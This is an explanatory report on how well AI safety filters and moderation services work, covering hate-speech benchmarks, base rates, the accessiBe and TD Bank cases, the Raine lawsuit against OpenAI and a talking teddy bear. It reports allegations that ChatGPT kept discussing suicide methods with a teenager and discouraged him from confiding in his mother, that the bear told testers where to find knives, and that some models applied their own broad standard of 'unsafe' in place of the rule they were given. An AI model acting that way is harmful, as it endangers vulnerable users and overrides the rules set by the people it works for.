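Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, used labelled messages to test five commercial services that screen text for websites, sending them about five million queries. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each offer one. The fifth, Perspective, comes from Jigsaw, which belongs to Google's parent company.

### Five services tested on hate speech

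The researchers tested only hate speech in English, between March and August 2024, using four collections of texts. The table gives results for two of them. In Civil Comments, which has 50,000 fairly long comments, the hatred is explicit. In the Social Bias Inference Corpus, which has 33,000 texts, people mostly imply it, for example through a stereotype.

| Service | Recall, explicit hate | False positive rate, explicit hate | Recall, implied hate | False positive rate, implied hate |
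|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 91.9% | 7.5% | 74.9% | 12.9% |
| Google | 98.2% | 58.4% | 77.6% | 50.3% |
| Jigsaw | 79.1% | 3.3% | 45.0% | 21.8% |
| Microsoft | 71.9% | 20.4% | 58.0% | 32.0% |
| OpenAI | 74.4% | 17.1% | 46.6% | 9.0% |

All five tools caught less of the implied hate, and two missed more than half of it. A buyer who saw only the recall figures would choose Google, which had the highest recall on both sets, but only because it flagged so much, including more than half of the harmless texts.

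The services made many of their mistakes because they relied on individual words. Words that name a group, such as "gay" or "jews", led them to flag harmless texts, while positive words such as "lucky" and "health" led them to miss hateful ones. In one collection, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people, although only 200 were hateful. Several services also flagged texts that argued against hate speech. A self-harm filter with the same weakness might flag a teenager's homework on suicide prevention and miss her remark that everyone would be happier without her.

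The labels aren't perfect either. When two of the researchers reread a sample of the mistakes in the other two collections, they thought roughly a tenth of the missed texts weren't hateful. The vendors have also had two years to improve their services. But the test is still a reason not to assume that a large company's filter works well, since Amazon's made far fewer mistakes than Google's or Microsoft's on the same comments.

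### Good results on the vendor's own data

Jigsaw measures Perspective's performance by AUC, the chance that the tool gives a randomly chosen hateful text a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Jigsaw reported AUCs between 0.97 and 0.99. Hartmann and colleagues got 0.97 on Civil Comments, a collection that Jigsaw itself had published, but only 0.83, 0.74 and 0.70 on the other three collections they tested.

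Jigsaw therefore reported its figure honestly, but the figure measured how well the tool did on texts like Jigsaw's own. An AI companion company whose users write differently would have learned little from it. Of the five vendors, Jigsaw still published the most that anyone could check.

A tool can also have a good AUC and still miss most of the harm. On a collection of implied hate speech written largely by a language model, Perspective's AUC was 0.83, but it caught only about 25% of the hateful texts, with a false positive rate of 1.2%. Its scores separated hateful texts from the others fairly well, so a lower threshold would have caught many more. Yet most of the vendors left customers to choose the threshold with little advice. Google told customers, "You should not depend on the scores for reliability or accuracy."

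### Newer filters, and harms that are harder to test

Deployers can now also use open models built as filters, such as Llama Guard. *Safety-Flag* (2026) compares four of these with general-purpose models doing the same job. The general-purpose models wrongly flagged 33% of harmless texts on average, and all four filters wrongly flagged a smaller share. But the share of harmful texts the filters caught varied more, and they could miss more when a harm fell outside the categories their developers had documented.

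*TRACE* (2026) found large differences among 18 filters. Some blocked a lot of safe content, others let through a lot of unsafe content, and only a few balanced the two reasonably well. In one example from the benchmark, two filters flagged a statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools, but another filter, which had a low false positive rate, let it through.

The customer's rule may also differ from the one in the test. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) explains that texts labelled as threats in standard test sets often contain obvious threatening words. A model can therefore do well on them and still miss less explicit hostility that a customer wants to catch. Some models also applied a broad standard of their own for what is unsafe instead of the rule they were given. If the companion company wants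 to catch hints about suicide, a vendor's 95% recall on explicit statements may be a very poor guide to how well the filter would do.

There is much less evidence on the harms that matter most to the companion company. Hartmann and colleagues didn't test self-harm messages, and implied hate speech is only a rough substitute for them. Nor did they test other languages, where earlier studies had often found that moderation software performs worse. They also note that OpenAI advised customers to split long texts into pieces of under 2,000 characters, without explaining what to do if the filter flags one piece and not the next. That matters for a companion chatbot because a teenager's despair may become obvious only over thirty messages, none of them worrying on its own. The clinicians' benchmark from Mpathic does use long conversations, but it tests how chatbots respond, not whether filters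 detect the risk.

Filters made for conversation may also be a poor fit for agents. An agent might delete a customer's records without producing any offensive text. *AprielGuard* (2025), which introduces a filter of the same name, compares it with five earlier ones, including Llama Guard, and lists none of the five as covering attacks on agents. The developer's comparison covers features and doesn't measure how many attacks each tool catches, but it gives deployers reason to worry if they have put one of the older filters on an agent.

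### When almost every message is harmless

Researchers often test filters on collections in which about half of the texts are harmful, but harmful messages make up a much smaller share of real traffic. Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 messages a day and 100 of them are harmful. A filter that catches 90% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones will flag 90 harmful messages and 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags will be correct.

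In a test with 1,000 harmful messages and 1,000 harmless ones, the same filter would flag 900 of the harmful messages and 10 of the harmless ones, so 99% of its flags would be right. A vendor could truthfully advertise that figure, but a deployer who installed the filter would find that about 111 of every 112 flags were false alarms. Overall accuracy is no better a guide, because a filter that never flagged anything would classify about 99.99% of the million messages correctly.

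The false positive rates that Hartmann and colleagues measured were all higher than 1%. At its measured rates for explicit hate speech, Perspective would flag 79 of the same million messages correctly and about 33,000 wrongly. Everyday traffic is probably easier to classify than a test set full of slurs and arguments about religion, so the real number of false alarms might be much lower.

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) gives some evidence on ordinary posts, though it tests general-purpose models rather than commercial filters. Human annotators flagged 2.4% of a random sample of posts, while Gemma 3 flagged 28% or 55%, depending on which examples of the rules it received. At the higher rate, only about one in 23 of its flags would be right even if it caught every post the annotators flagged. Nearly all the models flagged more than 90% of posts that moderators had already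 acted on, so a test on those posts alone would have missed the problem. Gemini 3.5 flagged less than 6% of the random posts, which suggests that some newer models can avoid most of these false alarms.

For a deployer that wants people to check its flags, 10,089 a day is too many. At one minute each, they would take 168 hours, or 21 reviewers working eight-hour shifts. The obvious solution is to raise the threshold, but the filter would then miss more harmful messages. How many more depends on how far apart its scores for harmful and harmless messages are. The table below starts from the filter in the example and assumes that both sets of scores follow bell curves of the same width.

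| False positive rate | Recall | Harmful messages flagged | Harmful messages missed | Harmless messages flagged | Share of flags that are right | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 90 | 10 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 21 |
| 0.1% | 70% | 70 | 30 | 1,000 | 6.5% | 2.2 |
| 0.01% | 46% | 46 | 54 | 100 | 32% | 0.3 |

Raising the threshold twice cuts the reviewing work from 21 people to a few hours for one person, and about a third of the flags are now real. But the filter misses 54 people in danger each day instead of 10. The company's head of safety would notice the shorter queue immediately but might never learn about the 44 additional people missed each day.

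Real scores don't follow bell curves, so the numbers will differ from one filter to another. Two filters with similar average results can also behave very differently when false positives have to be rare. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) found that filters do no better when they write out their reasoning before reaching a verdict. Na's own simpler filter, LeanGuard, kept far more of its recall at a strict false positive rate than the filter that reasoned. A buyer needs to know a filter's recall at the false positive rate it can tolerate.

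Showing a crisis line needs no reviewer and does little harm to the 9,999 people who don't need the line, so the companion company could keep a low threshold for that and a higher one for sending conversations to staff. Blocking at the low threshold would do more harm, because it would refuse harmless messages from 9,999 people a day. Determined users can find ways around a filter at any threshold.

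### The plug-in that promised accessible websites

Customers could have checked most of this before buying. The history of accessWidget, a plug-in for making websites usable by people with disabilities, suggests that many don't check, even when a tool's failures are easy to demonstrate.

Blind people often use screen readers, which read web pages aloud but work only if the pages have suitable labels and structure. The usual standard for web accessibility is the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, a list of technical criteria. In the United States, people who can't use a business's website can sue the business under the Americans with Disabilities Act, so many small businesses want a cheap way to comply.

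From 2019, a company called accessiBe offered them one. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) described the company's claims in a later complaint, *In the Matter of accessiBe Inc*. A customer added one line of code to its site, usually for $49 a month or $490 a year. accessiBe claimed that a menu letting visitors change such things as text size and contrast would immediately meet 30% of the guidelines' requirements. It said its AI would deal with the other 70% within 48 hours and then rescan the site every day to keep it compliant.

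The FTC alleged that many sites with the plug-in still had serious barriers. A screen reader would have described pictures of steak on one site as a "gluten-free item". One restaurant menu announced that the dessert tab was open while it displayed appetizers. Some visitors who navigated by keyboard could enter a search box but not leave it. The FTC didn't estimate what share of customers' sites had such problems, but it had little need to because accessiBe had promised that the plug-in would make any website compliant. It also alleged that accessiBe's own testers had found errors on nearly every site they checked by hand.

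Buyers who looked for independent opinions might also have been misled. According to the complaint, accessiBe paid a web design blog $1,900 for a favorable review, which it approved before publication and which did not at first disclose the payment. It also hired a marketing company to produce similar reviews and push criticism further down Google's search results.

accessiBe agreed to settle in January 2025, and the FTC made the order final that April. The company had to pay $1 million and stop claiming without evidence that its automated products could make any website compliant. The FTC can seek up to $51,744 for each later violation of the order. Because accessiBe settled, no court decided whether the allegations were true.

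The payment was small for a company that claimed on its home page to be trusted by more than 167,000 businesses. It comes to about $6 for each of them. Two other accessibility companies asked for an order that reflected more of the harm, but the FTC (2025) replied that the existing terms were comprehensive. The money was for refunds to the plug-in's buyers, so a blind visitor who had been unable to book a table or order a coat would get none of it.

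### What happened to the customers

Tribeca Skin Center, a dermatology practice in New York, bought accessiBe's plug-in in August 2022 and renewed it a year later. A blind person still sued the practice over its website in January 2024, and the practice sued accessiBe that June, according to *New Class Action Lawsuit against AccessiBe* (Law Office of Lainey Feingold, 2024). Two other small businesses with similar experiences later joined the case.

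All three had also been promised help if anyone sued them. According to *Two SDNY Decisions in One Week Show Courts Are Done Messing around* (2026), they say they got a report stating that their sites were compliant, an assurance that the lawsuit was invalid, and a referral to a lawyer they would have to pay themselves. In March 2026 a federal judge dismissed most of their claims against accessiBe but let them continue with a claim for breach of contract. The terms of service limited accessiBe's liability to $50 or six months of fees, whichever was more. The judge held that such a small limit could not protect a company from its own gross negligence, and that the allegation about accessiBe's testers made gross negligence plausible. The ruling lets the customers try to prove gross negligence but doesn't establish it.

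In a similar case, a blind customer sued a florist even though the florist was paying for a similar plug-in from another vendor, UserWay. A magistrate judge recommended letting the florist pursue UserWay under Delaware's consumer fraud law (Law Office of Lainey Feingold, 2025).

It is harder to say how often this happens. UsableNet's *2025 Year-End Digital Accessibility Lawsuit Report* counts 5,114 accessibility lawsuits in 2025, and its monthly figures show that 1,416 of them, or 28%, were against companies that already used a plug-in of this kind. UsableNet concludes that plug-ins don't reduce legal risk, but that follows only if no more than 28% of comparable websites use one. If 50% do, their owners are less likely to be sued than owners of sites without one. UsableNet doesn't say what percentage of websites use plug-ins, and it sells a competing service.

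accessiBe has its own example of a satisfied customer. In accessiBe's *How a New York plastic surgeon got a digital accessibility lawsuit dismissed*, a surgeon credits the company with quickly supplying documents that showed his efforts to make his site accessible. A vendor naturally chooses its best case for such a page. Even taken at face value, though, the story is about whether the plug-in protected the surgeon from a lawsuit, and a blind patient would want to know whether she could use his website.

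The eyewear company Moscot had a better result with its outside firm, the accessibility company Level Access, which it had worked with since May 2023. When a blind man sued, Level Access investigated every barrier he had listed and found that none would have stopped him from buying the sunglasses. He offered no evidence in reply, and a judge dismissed the case in March 2026. Moscot had paid to find out whether a customer could complete a purchase, which is much closer to testing for harm than installing a plug-in and trusting the vendor's description.

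The accessiBe case weakens the argument that a filter's poor performance should be hard to hide because anyone can test it. Anyone with a screen reader could have tested accessWidget in an afternoon, yet accessiBe sold it for about six years before the FTC's order. In some ways, a bad self-harm filter would be harder to expose. Accessibility has a detailed public standard, but the state laws on companion chatbots don't say what share of suicidal messages a company has to detect. A teenager also doesn't know that a filter has missed her message, whereas a blind visitor knows when she can't use a page.

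### Other false claims about AI

The FTC's case against Workado involved a product more like a safety filter, a classifier meant to tell whether a person or an AI had written a text. Workado advertised the tool as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing found it was 53% accurate on general content, which is little better than guessing at random if half the texts are AI-written. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit explains that the tool's developers had trained it almost entirely on academic writing, so it failed for much the same reason that Perspective did worse away from Jigsaw's own data. An order made final in August 2025 bars Workado from advertising the tool's accuracy without competent and reliable evidence.

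In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalized orders against Cox Media Group and two other firms, which agreed to pay a total of $930,000. It had accused them of deceiving customers about an AI marketing service they called "Active Listening". That case and the other two show that a US regulator will act when a vendor makes specific false claims about AI to its business customers.

They give much less protection against a vendor that makes no specific claim. Workado got into trouble over a testable number, and accessiBe over a promise about any website. A vendor that says only that its filter "helps detect signs of self-harm" could be telling the truth even if the filter catches only one suicidal teenager in ten. The companion company would have to ask the vendor for the filter's recall figure and the messages used to measure it.

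## Does anyone act on what the tools find?

Recall measures only whether the tool recognizes a dangerous message, which is one of four steps needed to make the user safer. The message also has to pass through the tool, which it may not if the deployer runs the tool on only part of the product. The flag then has to reach a person or program that can act on it, and the response has to help. If any of these steps fails completely, the others prevent no harm.

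### How a 90% filter can prevent 8% of the harm

Suppose 100 people in danger use the companion app in a day. The company filters typed messages but not voice calls, so the filter covers 60 of them. With a recall of 90%, it flags 54. The reviewers can't keep up, and only 30% of the flags reach somebody who can act, which leaves about 16 people. Half of the responses work, so the company protects about 8 people out of 100:

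0.60 × 0.90 × 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.081

The table shows what would happen if the company made one step perfect and left the others alone.

| Change | Share of harm prevented |
|---|---|
| No change | 8% |
| The filter catches every dangerous message it sees | 9% |
| The filter covers the whole product | 13.5% |
| Every response works | 16% |
| Every flag reaches someone who can act | 27% |

A perfect filter would protect one more person, while getting every flag to someone who can act on it would protect about 19 more. But tool vendors sell better filters, and the company would have to fix the queue itself.

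These percentages are invented, and in practice the steps affect each other. A lower threshold, for example, could produce more alerts than the reviewers can handle, so they would reach a smaller share of the real cases. Coverage can also mislead when people try to avoid detection. Software that checks 60% of a bank's payments may check much less than 60% of the money laundering, because launderers try to use payments it doesn't check.

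Software can take over the third step by showing a crisis line after every flag. If reviewers reach 30% of flagged users and help half of those, the crisis line would need to help only 15% of the users who see it to match them. The company could do both, but it would need to find out what users did afterwards to know whether either worked.

### What TD Bank left out

US law requires banks to watch for money laundering, and their monitoring works much like a guardrail with human reviewers. Software checks transactions against rules, such as one for large cash deposits by businesses. When a transaction matches a rule, an analyst reviews the alert, and the bank reports suspicious activity to the Treasury.

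TD Bank pleaded guilty in 2024 to conspiring to launder money and to failing to maintain a proper anti-money-laundering program. As part of the plea, the bank accepted the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* as true, so the evidence is firmer than in most corporate scandals. From January 2018 to April 2024, the bank's automated monitoring did not cover 92% of its transactions by number and 74% by value, or 14.6 billion transactions worth more than $18.3 trillion.

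The bank had chosen this coverage years earlier, when it stopped monitoring domestic electronic transfers through the clearinghouse that banks share, most checks, and transfers between accounts at the bank. Many of these transactions were low-risk, so the $18.3 trillion doesn't measure how much money criminals laundered. But for more than a decade the bank never systematically reviewed whether the exclusions still made sense. After a risk assessment in 2012, employees proposed monitoring the electronic transfers, but an executive rejected the idea. Another employee tried in 2019 and 2020, also without success.

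Cost was a large part of the reason. Executives expected every department to keep its budget flat each year, a policy they called the "flat cost paradigm". The bank spent less on its US anti-laundering program in 2021 than in 2018, although its profits rose about 26%. Each new rule would have created alerts that somebody had to review. From 2014 to late 2022, the bank added no rules and removed at least nine.

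The bank also largely stopped checking whether its thresholds were right. Between 2018 and 2022, it tested them for only one of about 40 rules. Yet the executive in charge of the US program had told an internal committee that another bank had got into trouble for dropping such tests.

Customers moved more than $75 billion through Zelle, a service for sending money between individuals, but the bank's monitoring of it was almost purely cosmetic. In August 2020 the bank added Zelle payments to two existing rules, which raised an alert if a customer received more than $10,000 or sent more than $9,000 in five days. But the bank capped personal Zelle activity at $10,000 in thirty days, so customers could hardly ever trigger either rule. In July 2021, executives told the bank's regulator that it was conducting "scenario based monitoring" of Zelle. This was literally true, so it would have satisfied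 a regulator who asked only whether the monitoring existed.

### What TD Bank did with its warnings

Some warnings did reach the bank. Da Ying Sze and his associates moved about $474 million through its branches, and he sometimes deposited more than $1 million in cash in a day. Throughout 2020, the executive in charge of the US program received reports that singled out companies in Sze's network. She was the only recipient, but she didn't read them carefully because she assumed other executives were getting them too.

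Branch employees also noticed the activity. One asked how it could not be money laundering, and a colleague replied, "oh it 100% is". The team that handled employees' reports was short-staffed and had a backlog. In August 2020 a manager approved a procedure that let the team tell branches to stop reporting certain customers unless their behavior changed or continued for more than 60 days. Several employees took this to mean that the bank accepted the risk. The companion company's reviewers could come to the same conclusion about their company if they kept escalating conversations and nobody replied.

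Even after the bank decided to drop a customer, closing the account took nearly four months on average from 2018 to 2021. For much of that time, one employee handled thousands of requests a year. Customers moved another $5.16 billion through accounts the bank had already decided to close.

Buying better software would not have fixed most of this. A TD Bank manager complained in an internal chat that the bank had not added a single new rule "since we first implemented SAS", apparently referring to the monitoring software from the company of that name. If so, the bank had a commercial tool, and the problem was how it installed, configured and staffed it. In 2011 the bank switched off a rule for large business cash deposits, planning to adjust it and turn it back on, but left it off until late 2022. That rule would have produced about 161 alerts on one laundering group's main account, where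 the software raised none.

TD Bank is an extreme case, and prosecutors chose it because it was so bad. The Department of Justice called the penalty its largest ever under the main US anti-laundering law, and the bank and its parent agreed to pay $1.8 billion in all. The case can't show how often purchased monitoring fails this way, but it shows that monitoring can fail at every step for years even after examiners, internal auditors and outside consultants have all warned the bank. Companion chatbot makers have far fewer people checking them than banks do.

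### The flags in Adam Raine's conversations

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of confiding in ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* alleges that OpenAI's moderation system analyzed every message and image he sent and flagged 377 messages for self-harm, scoring 181 of them above 50% and 23 above 90%. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. The parents say OpenAI could have stopped these conversations or sent them to human reviewers, but never stopped one. They point out that ChatGPT refused requests for copyrighted text.

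If these allegations are right, the first step worked and the second worked often. Even a very strict threshold of 0.9 would have left 23 warnings about one teenager, so the choice of threshold can't explain what happened. The filter did fail in his last hours, when he sent a photograph that showed how he planned to die and the filter gave it a self-harm score of 0%. His parents argue that OpenAI could have analyzed whole conversations, which would have made the pattern obvious.

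It isn't clear where all the scores came from. The complaint presents them as records OpenAI's systems made at the time, but it also refers to an "analysis" and to the Moderation API, the filter OpenAI offers to other companies. The family's lawyers may have run some of his messages through that filter later. In that case, those scores would show what OpenAI's technology could detect, but not what its live system had flagged.

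OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In its answer, it said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). His parents acknowledge that ChatGPT sometimes gave him crisis resources, but they object that it then continued the conversation, discussed methods, and discouraged him from confiding in his mother. So both sides agree that the third step, responding to the danger, happened at least in part. They disagree about whether the response was adequate and whether a better one would have saved him.

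A court may find it hard to determine what would have saved him. But if ChatGPT gave him the same advice a hundred times while he became more desperate, the advice was not working. A safety system that counted its referrals could have involved a person after the tenth.

On the day the parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions", so that ChatGPT might suggest a hotline at first but give a harmful answer many messages later. The parents say that GPT-4o, the model he used, scored 100% on handling requests for self-harm instructions when testers asked one question at a time, but 73.5% in tests with longer conversations. A deployer that tests its chatbot's crisis response only with single messages could miss the same problem.

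After the lawsuit, OpenAI promised to improve how it blocks harmful content and to make it easier to reach emergency services, experts and close contacts (Los Angeles Times, 2025). A Lebanese father has since sued over the death of his 15-year-old son, who died in April 2026, a year after Adam Raine. He alleges that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services when his son expressed suicidal thoughts. If he is right, the promised changes either were not in place for that conversation or did not work.

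Both cases are still open. A California judge agreed in February 2026 to coordinate twelve lawsuits against OpenAI, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) lists Raine among them. By December there were 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The two sides were still arguing about whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI would be exposed to stricter liability if it is a product.

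OpenAI built its own moderation system, so the Raine case isn't evidence about tool vendors. It counts a little against blaming outsourcing, since the alleged gap between detecting and responding appeared at a company that controlled the filter, the model and the app. But a deployer that buys a filter faces the same gap, because it still has to decide what should happen after the twentieth flag in a week. Closing the gap may be harder for the deployer than for OpenAI, because it can't retrain a rented model to respond differently.

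### The teddy bear that returned after a week

FoloToy, which sells talking toys, is closer to an ordinary deployer. Its teddy bear, Kumma, ran on an OpenAI model. In November 2025, testers from the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, reported that Kumma had told them where to find knives and matches in a home and had discussed sexual topics in detail. They also found that AI toys' safeguards tended to weaken as conversations went on. FoloToy stopped selling the bear and announced a safety audit, and OpenAI cut off FoloToy's access to its models. FoloToy resumed sales later that month, after what it described as a full week of review and testing.

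In this case outsiders reported the problem, and FoloToy responded within days, much faster than TD Bank closed suspicious accounts. But a fast response is little evidence that the fix worked. In a week, a company can rewrite the bear's instructions, add a filter, and repeat the conversations that caused the scandal. It is much harder to learn in that time how the bear behaves after an hour with a bored six-year-old. If FoloToy tested mainly what the consumer group had published, it could have fixed those answers and missed similar ones. A parent would learn more if the original testers tried new questions and long conversations than from the company's announcement.

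### Why a company may prefer not to look

TD Bank saved money by not looking for problems. A company may also avoid looking because its records could be used against it in court. This is part of the compliance trap that Garrett and Mitchell describe. They think a sound compliance program may even increase a company's risk of being sued, because it reveals the company's weak points to regulators, plaintiffs' lawyers and whistleblowers.

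The lawsuits against OpenAI show how warnings could become evidence against a company. Some of the most damaging figures in the Raine complaint are counts of warnings. In a separate Florida case, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI has replied that it could not have known what the shooter planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A company can make that argument more easily if it has no flagged conversation on file.

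Companies also have internal reasons not to test a program. Garrett and Mitchell note that a test costs money and may show that the program has to be replaced. That would make the people who chose it look bad. Regulators may not push for a test either, since it could show that a program they imposed in a settlement achieved nothing.

Garrett and Mitchell looked at what the hundred largest US companies publish about compliance. Almost all described an extensive program, but few disclosed any systematic attempt to measure its effects. Some may run tests and keep the results private, which would protect them but prevent other companies from learning from the results. Siemens, the German engineering company, had two outside monitors review its compliance program after it pleaded guilty in a bribery case in 2008. When reporters later asked for the monitors' reports, Siemens objected that they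 would give competitors a "free roadmap" to an effective program. The Justice Department supported the objection and a judge largely agreed, which kept other companies that wanted to prevent bribery from learning how the program worked, if it did.

The usual reply is that ignorance is a poor legal defense. Under negligence law, a company can be liable for a danger it should have discovered but didn't, and Adam Raine's parents are suing for negligence as well as for a defective product. Banking law makes it a crime to willfully fail to maintain a monitoring program, so TD Bank could not excuse itself by saying it had never looked at the $18.3 trillion in transactions.

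The reply is right about companies that don't look for problems at all, but a company can still look for them badly. The companion company can avoid measuring what share of suicidal expressions its filter catches, even where a state law requires it to detect them. In TD Bank's case, the government had to show that the bank's failures were willful, and many of the facts that help show this are warnings and rejected proposals that employees had put in writing. An executive who reads the plea might fix the monitoring, but might also draw the wrong lesson and tell employees to write less down.

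Negligence law also depends on someone discovering that a product contributed to the harm. Adam Raine's parents say they learned about ChatGPT's role only because they searched his devices after he died. Many families would not look there, or could not unlock the phone. If few harms lead to lawsuits, a company may calculate that a record of its failures would cost it more in the lawsuits it does face than it would save by helping to prevent others.

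Still, ignorance probably protects a chatbot company less than it protects a company whose employees pay bribes. A bribe may leave almost no trace outside the firm, but a user's account often keeps the whole conversation. An expert hired by the family can run it through a commercial filter in minutes and show a jury which messages the company would have seen if it had looked. The company would have trouble arguing that nobody could have known, and it would have no record of trying to help.

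To make it safer for companies to test themselves, Garrett and Mitchell propose keeping test data out of litigation. Companies would have to report on their efforts to find out whether their programs work, but those reports would be protected too. Watchdog groups tend to oppose such protections because they expect companies to use them to hide wrongdoing. For chatbots, much would depend on what the protection covered. If it covered only tests on sample messages, the companion company could measure its filter's recall without giving evidence to future plaintiffs. If it also covered flags on real users' conversations, a family could lose the best evidence that the company had seen a child in danger and done nothing.

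## Does the law reward owning a tool or preventing harm?

A law that kept test results out of court would reward companies for testing. Some existing laws give credit for a document, such as a written policy or a contract with a tool vendor. Others give credit for a process, such as testing a filter and reviewing its flags. A law can also ignore both and make the company pay according to the harm that occurred. If the companion company logs every message and reads none, it will do well under a law that rewards documents and badly under one based on process or harm.

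### The discount that almost nobody gets

Federal judges consult the US Sentencing Guidelines when they sentence a company. For many crimes, the judge starts with a base fine, usually the largest of the company's gain, the loss it caused, and an amount from a table. The judge then calculates a culpability score. According to the US Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing of Organizations* (2024), every company starts with 5 points. The judge adds points if, for example, senior managers took part in the crime or the company obstructed the investigation, and subtracts 3 if the company had an effective compliance program.

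The score determines two multipliers, which set the bottom and top of the fine range. The multipliers are 0.05 and 0.2 for a score of 0 or less, and 2 and 4 for a score of 10 or more. The table applies them to a base fine of $10 million.

| Company | Score | Range for the fine |
|---|---|---|
| No program | 5 | $10 million to $20 million |
| No program, but it cooperated and accepted responsibility | 3 | $6 million to $12 million |
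| Effective program | 2 | $4 million to $8 million |
| Effective program, and it cooperated and accepted responsibility | 0 | $0.5 million to $2 million |
| No program, but it also reported the crime before anyone else found it | 0 | $0.5 million to $2 million |
| At least 5,000 employees, and a senior executive took part | 10 | $20 million to $40 million |

An effective program therefore cuts the fine by 60%, but a company without one can do even better by promptly turning itself in.

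The program has to be "generally effective in preventing and detecting criminal conduct", so a written policy alone isn't supposed to be enough, although one failure doesn't disqualify a program. Named people have to run it, with adequate resources and direct access to the board. The company normally loses the credit if a senior executive took part in the crime or deliberately ignored it, or if the company unreasonably delayed reporting it.

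Judges have almost never given this credit. Grilli, Maass and Ray (2022), in *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines*, found that only 11 of the 4,946 organizations sentenced in fiscal years 1992 to 2021 received it. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Culpability Factors Applied to Determine Fines Imposed on Sentenced Organizations* shows that none of the 31 organizations to which judges applied the fine rules in fiscal 2024 received it. One of 36 received it in fiscal 2025, according to the Commission's *Sentenced Organizations*.

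The figure of 11 in 4,946 makes the credit look rarer than it is, because the fine rules don't cover environmental crimes and some others. Judges applied the rules to 2,421 of those organizations, so about one in 220 got the credit. Most of the rest couldn't claim it, because about 90% of sentenced organizations had no compliance program.

The Commission suggests that lacking a program may contribute to prosecution. That is plausible, but about 70% of the organizations had fewer than 50 employees, and small businesses probably seldom have formal programs whether or not they break the law. The data also leave out agreements in which prosecutors postpone or drop charges, which a company might get because its program impressed them. So credit for a program could matter much more before a case reaches a judge than at sentencing.

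These figures weaken one part of Krawiec's case, because judges have shown little leniency to convicted firms with paper programs. But the figures don't show that the Guidelines reward good programs either. Grilli and colleagues could not say how the 11 successful programs met the requirements, because the court reports didn't describe them fully. None of the 11 organizations had reported its own crime, and seven had received extra points because people in authority took part in the crime or tolerated it. The Commission considers the wide acceptance of its criteria to be the Guidelines' most significant achievement, but wide acceptance doesn't measure how many crimes the criteria have prevented.

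### When a harassment policy is enough

The other older model is the defense that the Supreme Court gave employers in 1998 in *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* and *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth*, two cases about supervisors who harassed employees. The Court held that an employer is liable for such harassment and has no defense if it led to the employee being fired, demoted or treated in a similar way. Otherwise, the employer can escape liability by proving both that it took reasonable care to prevent and promptly correct harassment and that the employee unreasonably failed to use its complaint procedure or avoid the harm in some other way.

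The Court required more than a written policy. The city that employed Beth Ann Faragher as a lifeguard lost her lawsuit even though it had a policy against harassment, which it had never distributed to the lifeguards.

Some lower courts have asked employers to do little more than distribute a policy. In *Barrett v. Applied Radiant Energy* (2001), a federal appeals court treated distributing one as "compelling proof" that the employer had taken reasonable care. An employee could rebut that proof only by showing that the employer had acted in bad faith or that the policy was defective or didn't work. She would have to show this without easy access to the employer's records of earlier complaints.

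Under a similar rule for chatbots, the family of a teenager who died would have to prove that the companion chatbot company's filter didn't work, while the company held the logs and settings.

### AI laws in December 2026

The newer AI laws differ widely in what they give companies credit for. The table includes laws that give no credit, because those laws also affect how much a tool is worth to the company that buys it.

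| Law | Status in early December 2026 | What it rewards or requires | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas HB 149 | In force since January 2026 | No state penalty for violations the company finds in certain ways | Process |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Due to start in January 2027 | Notices, records and human review, with 60 days to fix many violations | Mostly documents |
| California SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | A published protocol for suicidal users, with damages for people whom a violation injures | Document and process, then outcome |
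| California AB 316 | In force since January 2026 | No credit, and no defense that the AI acted by itself | Outcome |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed in September 2026 | Outside assessment of AI systems and of companies' controls | Process |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | A presumption of compliance for following official standards | Document and process |
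| EU Product Liability Directive | Applies to products sold from 9 December 2026 | No general credit for effort | Outcome |

#### Texas: credit for finding the problem

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* forbids companies from developing or deploying AI with the intent to encourage self-harm, among other things. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and must give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing. A company that doesn't fix it can face a penalty of up to $200,000 per violation, or up to $40,000 a day if the violation continues.

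The act also contains a safe harbor, a rule that removes or reduces a company's liability if it took specified steps. A company isn't liable if it discovers the violation through feedback, testing such as red-teaming, or following state agencies' guidelines. It can also rely on its own internal review, but only if it substantially complies with a recognized risk framework. The act names the generative AI profile published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

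Law firms describe this rule differently. Baker Botts lists compliance with NIST's framework as a safe harbor by itself. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* says the company must also discover the violation itself, and the wording of the act supports that reading. A tool vendor could sell a certificate of NIST compliance as sufficient legal protection only if Baker Botts's reading is correct.

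The Texas rule partly avoids the compliance trap because it gives legal protection to companies that look for problems. But it doesn't require them to fix what they find. A company could discover through testing that its chatbot was breaking the law, do nothing, and still argue that it was not liable. A judge might well reject that argument, but the legislature could have prevented it by also requiring the company to fix the problem to qualify for protection.

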